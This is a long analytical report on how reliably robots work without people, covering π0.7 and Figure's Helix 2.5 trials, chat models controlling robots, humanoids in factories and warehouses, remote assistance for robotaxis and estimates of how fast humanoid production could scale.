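The best-known result from π0.7 concerns transferring a skill from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on small, light robot arms and had none from a pair of UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier industrial machines with a different gripper. π0.7 folded T-shirts on the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts, and it didn't simply replay the smaller robot's movements. People who steered the small arms usually approached the cloth from an angle, while π0.7 brought the big arms straight down, which suits their position over the table better.

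For comparison, Physical Intelligence asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators, with 375 hours of practice on average, to fold shirts with the UR5e arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. They got slightly further than the model in the attempts they didn't finish, so their average progress through the task was 90.9%, against 85.6% for π0.7. The results are close, but the operators would presumably improve within a day, whereas π0.7 would need more training.

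π0.7 could also do some short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded on a robot, such as pressing the plunger of a French press and wiping a pair of headphones. Longer ones were beyond it. When someone simply asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it failed. But when a person talked it through the job, one step at a time ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"), it did much better. Physical Intelligence then used the records of this coaching to train the planner, and afterwards the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with the coach. Nobody had to steer its arms at any stage.

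Coaching is an easy way to teach, much like a foreman teaching an apprentice. It also showed that the robot could make the movements but couldn't work out which ones were needed, or in what order. In a society without workers, some other system would have to do the coaching.

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks it had seen in training, and 60 to 80% of the time at unseen tasks or on robots that had never done the task. At 80% a task, a repair made up of five unfamiliar tasks would succeed only a third of the time, unless the robot could recover from its mistakes.

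It is also hard to verify that a task is "unseen". Physical Intelligence admits that its training data has grown too large and varied for anyone to say for certain what is in it. A skill may appear under another label or as part of a different task. The robot data contained no air fryer tasks of the kind in the test, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from elsewhere. The company argues that generalisation consists of combining known skills in new ways, and that a customer won't care whether a behaviour is truly new.

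That is a fair answer for a customer, but it is less useful for predicting how a robot would do in a chemical plant, where less of the task may be familiar. In another experiment, Physical Intelligence retrained π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data, and it did far worse on new tasks than a version retrained without a random fifth. Transfer to new tasks therefore seems to depend heavily on how many different things the robot has already seen someone do.

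### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran a larger test in September 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video of its humanoids doing housework in them. He called working in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics".

The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5 and did three chores they had learned elsewhere. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that Figure set the scoring criteria before the trials, used the same version of the model for a given chore in every home, gave no credit for partly done chores, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*, a Taiwanese report on the test, gives the success rates for each chore.

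| Chore | What the robot had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Get the pillows and both duvet corners into the top third of the bed and smooth the cover, within a minute per pillow and per side | 67% |
| Folding towels | Fold each towel so that its corners met to within an inch, in three minutes or less | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, at a minute or less per toy | 40% |

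Леви's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. The strict scoring lowers the tidying result in particular, because a robot that has to collect 14 toys and manages each one 94% of the time will collect them all in only about 40% of attempts. But a household wants all three chores done, and if success at one had no bearing on the others, a robot would complete all three about one time in six.

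Figure trained a second model with the same design, settings and recordings of the three chores. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people going about their lives. The model without Index succeeded in 9% of attempts (8.3%, according to Леви), compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. Figure scored the trials blind, and over hundreds of attempts the gap is too large to be luck.

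Index contains more than 16 million videos, which Figure collects through a phone app and wearable cameras. More than 86,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, as much as 2,100 people filming around the clock. Brooks criticised this approach for leaving out touch. The Helix 2.5 result is good evidence that such video helps a robot navigate an unfamiliar room and handle the objects in it. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's criticism, because picking up toys and straightening a duvet take little delicacy.

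The robot showed some sign of noticing its own failures. In one video, described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), it fails to grasp the last object on the floor, changes its angle and tries again unprompted. According to the same report, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels. A person also handed the robot its basket, so the video doesn't quite show it doing the whole job on its own.

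Some of Figure's peers say its model can't generalise at all, according to the headline of *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. If Figure's numbers are right, that is too harsh about new homes and objects. Whether the model generalises to new tasks remains an open question, because Figure never asked the robot to do a fourth chore. Figure chose the chores, ran the test and published the results itself, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

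Neither company scored how well its robots kept track of people. Figure's rule about safety interventions is relevant, but the residents were away from home, so the robots did not have to avoid them.

### Chat models at the controls

Figure and Physical Intelligence train networks specially for robots. Berman and colleagues instead tested how a general chat model with no robotics training controls a robot. Depending on the setup, the model could set the force in each motor directly, write a program to do so, train its own controller, or give orders to a controller that someone else had trained.

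Results depended as much on how a model controlled the robot as on which model it was. Several models wrote Python programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for the nearly two seconds the test required. When the models controlled the joints directly, most did badly, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models computed their responses. No model got a humanoid up from the floor by any method. In LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, models that directed a robot arm step by step completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks.

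The navigation tests come closest to measuring the awareness needed in a pump room. The model steers a four-legged robot, which can already walk, using the robot's camera. For example, it has to find a ball hidden behind walls, or judge from the camera view after a turn whether the robot turned far enough. In one task, the researchers secretly distort its commands, and it has to notice that the robot is drifting off course. In another, it follows markers to a goal, then has to find its way back after the markers vanish.

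The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tasks testing perception and reasoning in unfamiliar places. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than its predecessor at checking its turns, but the score fell from 15% to 3% on a task with invisible walls, where the robot has to change its route after hitting something it can't see. Models still failed when they had to remember the layout over time or carry out a long plan without feedback.

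Scores on Embody, the study's overall 0-to-1 scale for the other tests, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The study came out in July 2026, so newer models probably score higher. But a model that can write a working balance program, a job that once took a specialist, still can't reliably pick up a plate.

Chat models did far better at these kitchen tasks when they supervised a vision-language-action model (the controller) than when they directed the arm themselves, but the combination still did worse than the controller alone. Supervision by older chat models removed most of the controller's performance, while supervision by the best recent ones reduced it only a little. The newer ones were better at recognising when a movement proposed by the controller would fail, and less likely to accept whatever it proposed. On tasks that the controller couldn't do alone,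 the strongest chat models improved results.

### Minds or bodies

Cotra suspects robots' minds hold them back more than their bodies do, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. In their conversation, Lee disagrees, stressing the human hand and the body's ability to work for decades on modest amounts of energy. He also thinks good bodies could partly make up for poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs if robots were cheap and reliable.

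Teleoperation can test this. If a person can do a job by controlling the robot, its body is good enough for that job, and any failure when the robot works alone comes from the software. By this test, Cotra has a strong case. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence trained its robots for his challenges on hundreds of demonstrations by teleoperators. People could therefore do those jobs with the same simple grippers, while the robots on their own succeeded only about half the time. In Figure's comparison, too, the same robot went from 9% to 56% when only its training changed.

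In the T-shirt test, by contrast, a person operating the UR5e arms did no better than π0.7, which suggests that the limit had become the arms themselves or the awkwardness of controlling them remotely. Tests of this kind also don't measure wear, which is Lee's other worry. A gripper that can turn a key today may not last a month. So Cotra seems to be right about why a robot fails at a given chore today, but Lee may still be right about why using it for that chore for ten years is unaffordable.

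Even if robots' minds are the main problem, better chatbots won't necessarily solve it. Reasoning in text may not carry over to physical work, and the results from Berman and colleagues are the best evidence for this view. Helix 2.5 provides some further evidence. Figure trained it from scratch on videos of human behaviour, whereas its predecessor started from a model trained on language and pictures.

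Evidence from π0.7 complicates this. It is built on a general model of language and images, and its ability to follow unusual requests improved further when it was given pictures from a network trained on web data. Knowledge from text and images seems to help a robot decide what to do, but learning how to do it appears to require recordings of bodies in motion, or practice. This would also explain why adding a chat model to a trained controller helps mainly on tasks the controller can't manage alone. If so, robots will get better planners with little extra work as language models improve, while their skill at moving and handling things will depend on how fast companies can gather physical data.

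Nobody knows how long the remaining gap will take to close. Lee recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving car software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

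## Robots at work in factories, warehouses and on roads

Waymo's cars carry paying passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and autonomous robots do paid work in factories and warehouses. All of them still rely on people to step in at times. To judge whether a society could run without workers, the most useful number would be how often people have to step in, but companies rarely publish it.

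### Lights-out factories

Scripted machines came close to production without people long before today's robot models. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, uses robots to assemble new robots. *Direct input and output system*, a paper on its methods, describes a manufacturing system meant to run unattended for 30 days. By 2003 FANUC was making about 50 robots a day this way, with the lights, heating and air conditioning off.

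In Cotra's terms, the output of such a plant without people, *M*, stays above zero for a month, after which the plant needs supplies. Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric devised the material-handling system that keeps the machines stocked until then.

Shinichi Tanzawa, who ran FANUC's European business, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that FANUC had more than 4,000 robots in its own factories, some of which had only a handful of people working in them. Most of the staff were engineers behind the scenes, whose phones sounded an alarm when something went wrong. He didn't say how often the alarms went off.

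FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes more than two decades of efforts to reduce stoppages at a plant that cuts, bends, welds and paints sheet metal into cabinets for robot controllers. The first building opened in 2000 and suffered from minor stoppages. In the second, from 2011, FANUC changed the layout, added buffer stocks, gave the robots cameras and reduced trouble with their cables. The third, from 2016, had more inspection. FANUC then rebuilt the first, replacing some cables with wireless devices and adding machines that clean the bending dies. The rebuilt plant has run since 2022, and FANUC aims to operate it for long hours with "minimal staff". Its robots repeat a few operations on parts that FANUC designs itself, which is about as favourable a case for automation as a factory could offer.

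Other lights-out plants also rely on people for some of the work. Some machine shops run their cutting machines unattended on nights and weekends, but people set up the next batch of metal and take away the finished parts. A Philips razor factory in the Netherlands had 128 robots and nine people checking quality at the end. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, has a "dark" phone factory in Beijing with 11 automated lines that can make 10 million phones a year, but it assembles parts made in other factories that employ workers.

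Tesla tried to skip most of the gradual refinement of automation when it filled the production line for its Model 3 car with robots, and it fell far behind schedule. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake and that humans were underrated. By then Tesla had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts. Musk also told investors about a robot that kept failing to pick up the fluffy mats it was supposed to lay on battery packs. Tesla eventually discovered that the cars didn't need the mats.

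### Humanoids on production lines

In many automated factories, people still load parts from bins into the scripted machines. Humanoid makers are targeting these jobs first. Global shipments of humanoids reached nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*, but only a few factories have published results.

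City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes how ZhaoFeng, a Chinese company that makes wheel-hub bearings for cars, put 15 Kuavo humanoid robots from Leju Robotics at 15 workstations to load and unload parts. After a year, they had worked about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 seconds.

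Those totals are small for 15 robots. If the whole group worked 1,000 hours, each robot worked about 67 hours in a year. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, it handled only four parts an hour. One skilled worker could have loaded all 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks.

ZhaoFeng's case for using humanoids rests on adaptability. A fixed arm could load a part in 10 seconds, but it can't adapt when the tooling changes. Small and medium-sized firms often switch products, so people usually do the loading. The Kuavos handle more than ten types of part, with inner diameters of 80 to 120 mm. At first they couldn't hold the parts steadily, which took about 15,000 practice grasps to fix. Oil on the floor, people walking past and changes in the light also caused trouble that laboratory training hadn't prepared them for. The robots can now calibrate their positions outside working hours,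 which could give one production line two or three extra hours a day.

Xiaomi has tested humanoid robots in its Beijing car factory. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that in March 2026 a robot took self-tapping nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them in a fixture for tightening. It worked for three hours without help and succeeded 90.2% of the time, within the line's 76-second cycle. If it made one attempt per cycle, it failed about 14 times in 142 attempts, or about once every 13 minutes.

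TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 98% by July. Xiaomi had also added two jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins, each with a 90% success rate. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the company did not report the cycle time, the number of parts, the hours the robot was available or how much of the work it did autonomously.

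In November Xiaomi released a video, sped up 100 times, of an eight-hour shift at the side-panel station. The company said the robot had met the station's needs for the day and had detected and corrected problems by itself. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica*, a Brazilian report, notes that Xiaomi did not give the number of panels or the success rate over the shift, or say whether anyone intervened or how the robot got its power. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to a McKinsey estimate that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti cites, so somebody or something probably recharged the robot or changed its battery. At one point in the video, a wheeled robot with a humanoid torso helps the two walking ones. Eight hours is an advance on three, but without a success rate it is unclear whether the robot has improved on July's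 90%.

Figure's humanoid robots worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours, on ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. A robot placed three parts at a time on a welding fixture, each to within 5 mm, and ordinary industrial arms did the welding. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), the pilot used two robots.

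Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. It did not publish the robots' results for placement or interventions. The total of 90,000 parts equals 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at 84 seconds each. During the other 550 hours or so, the robots must have been waiting for the line, working more slowly than the target, or standing still. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so 99% accuracy allows about four bad loads a shift, which the robot would have to correct without help to meet the intervention target.

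The forearm broke down more often than any other part because Figure had packed motors and electronics for three kinds of wrist movement into a small space that got hot. Figure simplified the wiring in its next model, Figure 03. Vedomosti reports that Figure 03 went to the same plant in June 2026 to take unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on trolleys in the right order.

Humanoids' speed has also improved. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged Figure's robot about four times slower than an average worker at turning parcels barcode-down on a conveyor belt. In May, Figure had a robot and a person do a similar job for ten hours. Vedomosti reports that the robot handled 12,732 parcels and the person, who stopped for lunch and toilet breaks, handled 12,924. The robot made more mistakes. In five minutes of the live stream, the newspaper's reporter saw it misplace two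 parcels, out of the roughly 100 it would have handled in that time.

### The arithmetic of reliability

An average success rate of *p* means one failure in every 1/(1 − *p*) attempts. The table applies this formula to success rates that companies or news outlets have given for humanoid robots at work.

| Robot | Where | Success rate | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMND 01 Alpha | Siemens, Erlangen | above 90% | more than 10 |
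| Apollo 2 | Mercedes-Benz plants | 96% | 25 |
| Digit | Warehouses | about 98% | 50 |
| Xiaomi's humanoid (July) | Nut-loading station | 98% | 50 |
| Kuavo | ZhaoFeng | above 98% | more than 50 |
| AgiBot G2 | Longcheer, an electronics maker | 99.99% | 10,000 |

At ZhaoFeng, a 98% success rate on 60,000 parts means up to 1,200 failures in 1,000 hours, or about one an hour. A worker can deal with one dropped bearing an hour while doing another job. Whether that rate is acceptable to a factory depends on how long each failure takes to clear and what else stops in the meantime.

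Suppose a robot makes *r* attempts an hour and a person needs *m* minutes to clear each failure. Then one person can look after at most

*N* = 60 / [*r* × (1 − *p*) × *m*]

robots. With 100 attempts an hour and three minutes per failure, *N* is 10 at a success rate of 98%, 20 at 99% and 2,000 at 99.99%. The real numbers would be lower, because failures don't politely wait their turn. The formula also explains why companies care so much about the last fraction of a percent: going from 98% to 99% sounds trivial but halves the staff.

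Failures also multiply along a sequence of steps, as in the pump procedure. For a chain of 100 steps, the chances of getting through without a failure are:

- 0.98^100 ≈ 13%
- 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
- 0.9999^100 ≈ 99%

Kris Hauser, who heads Samsung's robotics laboratory, said in September 2026 that factories would need humanoids with a success rate of about 99.99%, and that 99% would not be enough, according to the Indian magazine Business Today. Samsung hopes to run its factories mostly on AI and robots by 2030. The higher figure may reflect how failures add up along a production line. On a line of 100 stations, each with Xiaomi's 76-second cycle, 99% reliability at every station would mean an average of one failure per cycle. At 99.99%, the line would have a failure about every two hours, or about four in an eight-hour shift.

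Xiaomi, however, put its robot one percentage point behind the workers at the nut station, so the workers succeed only about 99% of the time, and the factory still makes cars. A worker who fumbles a nut picks it up and tries again, and colleagues further down the line catch some of the remaining mistakes. A robot may jam the fixture or fail to notice its mistake. The 99.99% requirement therefore seems to apply to failures that someone else must clear. A robot that got only 98% right at the first attempt, but fixed 99.5% of its own mistakes, would meet it. Xiaomi's claim that its robot corrects problems by itself may therefore matter more than the length of the robot's shift, and it would be useful to know how often the robot does so.

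AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, seems to have reached a 99.99% success rate on one job. In June 2026 its G2 robot carried out 64,828 operations at Longcheer during a 64-hour live stream, according to Vedomosti. That is one operation every three and a half seconds, with six or seven failures in total. Hauser's number is therefore within reach for short, repetitive movements at a fixed station, but a hundred such operations would still fall far short of replacing a pump.

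### Warehouses

Robots have advanced further in warehouses than on assembly lines, because moving a box requires less precision than fitting a part, and most mistakes damage only the box. Rivière and Denain gave picking and placing varied items their top grade, production deployment. Roboticists they interviewed estimated that reliability in such warehouses is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%.

One example is Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot that puts items into fabric storage pods and takes them out. It measures how hard it is gripping and works at close to human speed in an area that people stay out of. Its success rate covers only the items it attempts. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the millions of products the company sells, and that it recognises when it can't move an item and asks a person to take over. Even if it never failed on the items it attempts, people would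 still have to handle about a quarter of the product range. According to The Robot Report, Vulcan stows items in the upper rows, which people find hard to reach, while people would mainly fill the middle shelves.

Putting an item away is hard when the pod is nearly full. *Stow* (2025), an engineering paper on the stowing robot, analyses its latest 100,000 attempts in a large working warehouse. People checked and labeled every outcome, including successes, attempts that stowed nothing and cases of damage. The robot did well when it put an item into an empty gap or on top of a stack. It did worse when it first had to sweep other items aside, which involves a lot of contact with items whose exact shape and position it doesn't know. Some failures, such as leaving an item sticking out of the bin, might cause trouble only later, when the pod moves.

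Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads boxes from trucks and containers onto a conveyor. Boston Dynamics (2026) advertises a speed of 600 to 800 boxes an hour, while DHL Group, a logistics company that uses the robot, gives "up to 500". A DHL manager told Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics* that a person may be faster for the first hour but can't keep up that pace for even two hours.

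Warehouse staff use a tablet to drive Stretch, Boston Dynamics' truck-unloading robot, from its charger to the loading door. One customer in a Boston Dynamics brochure likes being able to unload when no shift is on duty, with "just one operator putting Stretch into a truck". Ideally, that operator would then leave the robot alone for an hour or two, until it signalled that the truck was empty. In practice, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL*, the truck may contain items the robot was not designed to handle, and the operator has to deal with them.

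Humanoid robots are some way behind. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), GXO, a large logistics company, will test Apptronik's Apollo in its warehouses from 2027. It may take up to 1,000 of the robots over four years, but only if the trials meet agreed productivity and safety targets.

### People on call

Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two companies that use its models with paying customers and rely on remote staff to take over when a robot gets stuck. One of them, Weave, has robots that fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists help them produce presentable folds. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the general training of its model, the specialists stepped in half as often per load.

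The other company, Ultra, packs online orders in warehouses. On one full shift, its robot worked autonomously 96.4% of the time. At that rate, a person would control it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If the robots never needed help at the same time, one person could look after about 28 of them.

Driverless taxis have reached similar ratios. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, reports that the Chinese company WeRide went from 10 cars per assistant to 40 in a year, although it still had three per assistant in Saudi Arabia. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, had 20 cars per assistant.

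Waymo's human assistants advise its cars but don't steer them. When a car is unsure, for example about how to get around an obstacle, it requests advice and keeps driving or waits while a person looks at the scene. The car can reject the advice. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter, published with those of Aurora, Tesla and other companies (2026), that the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. Tesla allows its assistants to drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

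The ratio of cars to assistants is a rough guide to how much help the cars need. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, so each hour of an assistant's time supports about 340 miles and 34 trips. But these figures don't show how often an assistant's answer makes a difference. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often people step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret.

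Advice from remote assistants can also make a car less safe. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says that if a human assistant fails to respond for any reason, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is a sensible design while there are people to protect. But if all the assistants left for good, each truck would keep delivering only until it reached a situation it couldn't handle alone, and then it would park. Companies won't say how many requests for help need an answer, so outsiders can't tell whether it would take a day or a year for all the trucks to stop.

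Mining companies have long used driverless trucks, and mines suit them well. Rio Tinto's trucks carry iron ore in Western Australia on private roads with no pedestrians or public traffic, while staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 km away. People still maintain the trucks and drive many of the other vehicles on those roads.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these requests rose sharply and created a backlog, so some cars waited in the street.

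More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during the blackout, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later city hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

If about as many assistants were on duty then as in February, there were more than 20 stalled cars for each of them. The earlier formula for *N* assumes that failures happen one at a time and independently. One assistant for 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary Saturday, but a power cut disrupts every car in the neighbourhood at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident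 an "operational management failure".

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages to help them cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and has changed how it ranks urgent problems. These fixes may well prevent a repeat of this failure, but people devised them after studying it, and the next large disturbance may be a flood or a failed phone network. Factories would face the same problem if a batch of slightly misshapen parts reached all of their robots on the same morning.

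### The jobs that firms give to robots

Managers start with jobs that robots are likely to do well. Rivière and Denain note that a warehouse or factory can be arranged around its robots and then kept the same, which isn't possible on a building site. The best jobs for robots are also simple and repetitive, and leave time to recover from a mistake. ZhaoFeng's loading and the handling of Xiaomi's nuts, BMW's sheet metal and Stretch's boxes all fit this description. Firms sometimes also use robots for humane reasons, as with Vulcan's work on high shelves.

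Such choices make sense for the firms, but they give outsiders a flattering sample. A 98% success rate at loading bearings does not show that a robot would do as well at the next job. Vedomosti, citing Reuters, describes a robot that learned a job at one workstation but failed at the neighbouring one, where the equipment, layout and lighting were slightly different. An October 2026 study by Germany's Fraunhofer research institute, also cited by Vedomosti, found that any work with more complex handling or improvisation still needed human supervision. City News Service's account of ZhaoFeng puts humanoids at least eight years away from doing a car factory's more technical work, such as fitting wiring, welding, painting and polishing. That forecast could be too cautious, given that the failure rate of Xiaomi's robot fell by about four fifths in four months, but improvement at one station does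 not guarantee progress at the others.

The jobs that remain are also hard to count, because automation breaks them up. Salvador (2026) describes research on this by Leah Kaplan and colleagues at George Washington University in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. When a taxi loses its driver, some of the driver's tasks pass to several other people, some merge into new jobs, and automation creates new tasks. A cleaner, a customer service agent and a field crew now deal with the dirty seats, forgotten phones and breakdowns that the driver used to handle.

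In a separate study, Kaplan and colleagues interviewed 27 experts and modelled the staff that a driverless taxi service would need. They estimated that it would have 57% to 76% fewer frontline jobs than an ordinary taxi service, leaving 24 to 43 jobs for every 100. The estimate depends on how many cars each person can support. At WeRide that number quadrupled in a year, so the share of remote assistants could shrink quickly.

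Other jobs may not shrink as fast. Waymo told Markey that remote assistants were a small part of the staff behind its cars, which also included mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the chargers, people who prepare the cars for passengers, security guards, building workers, and drivers who test the technology. Better driving software would reduce how often cars need remote help, but it wouldn't change tyres or repair chargers. Much of this work resembles the pump replacement. Among the deployments described here, only FANUC's die-cleaning machines do any maintenance, and they clean one kind of tool in one plant.

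## Estimates of the robots, parts and people an automated industry needs

Even if engineers solved movement, perception and reasoning tomorrow, and a software update let every humanoid do any manual job as well as a trained person, manufacturers have shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids. People would have to build the rest of the robots an automated industry needs, and people or machines would then have to repair them, supply their parts and make their chips.

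### Humanoids shipped so far

Analysts' counts of humanoid robots differ, but not by much. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites an Omdia estimate of more than 13,000, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a figure of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter.

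Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, a little over three times its count for 2025. At that pace, shipments double about every seven months.

Few of these robots do industrial work. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of the first half's shipments went into entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots that greet customers. Most of the third quarter's growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and Counterpoint still classed factory and warehouse robots as proof-of-concept projects. This growth is a weak basis for forecasting industrial use, because theme parks don't need robots that can work 20 hours a day for years.

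### Gears and factories

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026), the Epoch AI researchers who also graded robots' skills, ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that demand would then be almost unlimited and that money would be no obstacle. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and look for what would run out first as production rose.

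Most parts would not run out. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The exception is the reducer, a set of precision gears between a motor and a joint. A small motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that the motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Dividing the world's yearly output of a part by the number in each robot gives a ceiling on humanoid production:

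| Type of reducer | Made per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (often elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and fingers) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Gear supply therefore limits output to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 level. The real limit is lower, because this figure leaves no gears for other buyers. Dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the number of reducers per robot could triple if enough companies built similar hands.

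The limit set by gear supply can rise, though. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but factories can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase in gear output by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think very strong demand could bring an increase of 10 to 30 times.

Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, and six to nine months is probably the best case in China. Outside China a new plant usually takes two years or more, although converting a car plant may take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them.

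These last figures depend on an optimistic assumption. Denain and Rivière derive the floor space from RoboFab, the factory that makes Agility's Digit, by assuming that it reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, though it currently makes 150 to 500. Their result is close to what car factories achieve, so it is plausible for a mature industry, but nobody has yet built humanoids that efficiently. Agility also plans to employ 500 people in RoboFab's 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, the estimated floor space would need nearly 800,000 workers.

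### Wartime precedents

Denain and Rivière also looked at what happened when a war suddenly increased demand for complicated products. The table shows the ratio of each year's output to the previous year's, before and after demand rose.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
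| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then suppose that the shock for robots comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold yearly growth, which would bring output to about 9 million a year after three years. Multiplying by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold growth and about 33 million a year. They round the range to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

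The starting point looks reasonable so far. The 16,000 shipments in the third quarter equal an annual rate of 64,000, and doubling every nine months from there would give just over 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

Denain and Rivière get lower numbers when they take gears and building times into account. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed production. On that basis, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

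The lower range is more credible than the wartime one because it is based on parts and buildings that companies would need anyway. Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks, and the US still took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. However, a machine that could replace most manual labour would be worth more to its makers than any product in the table.

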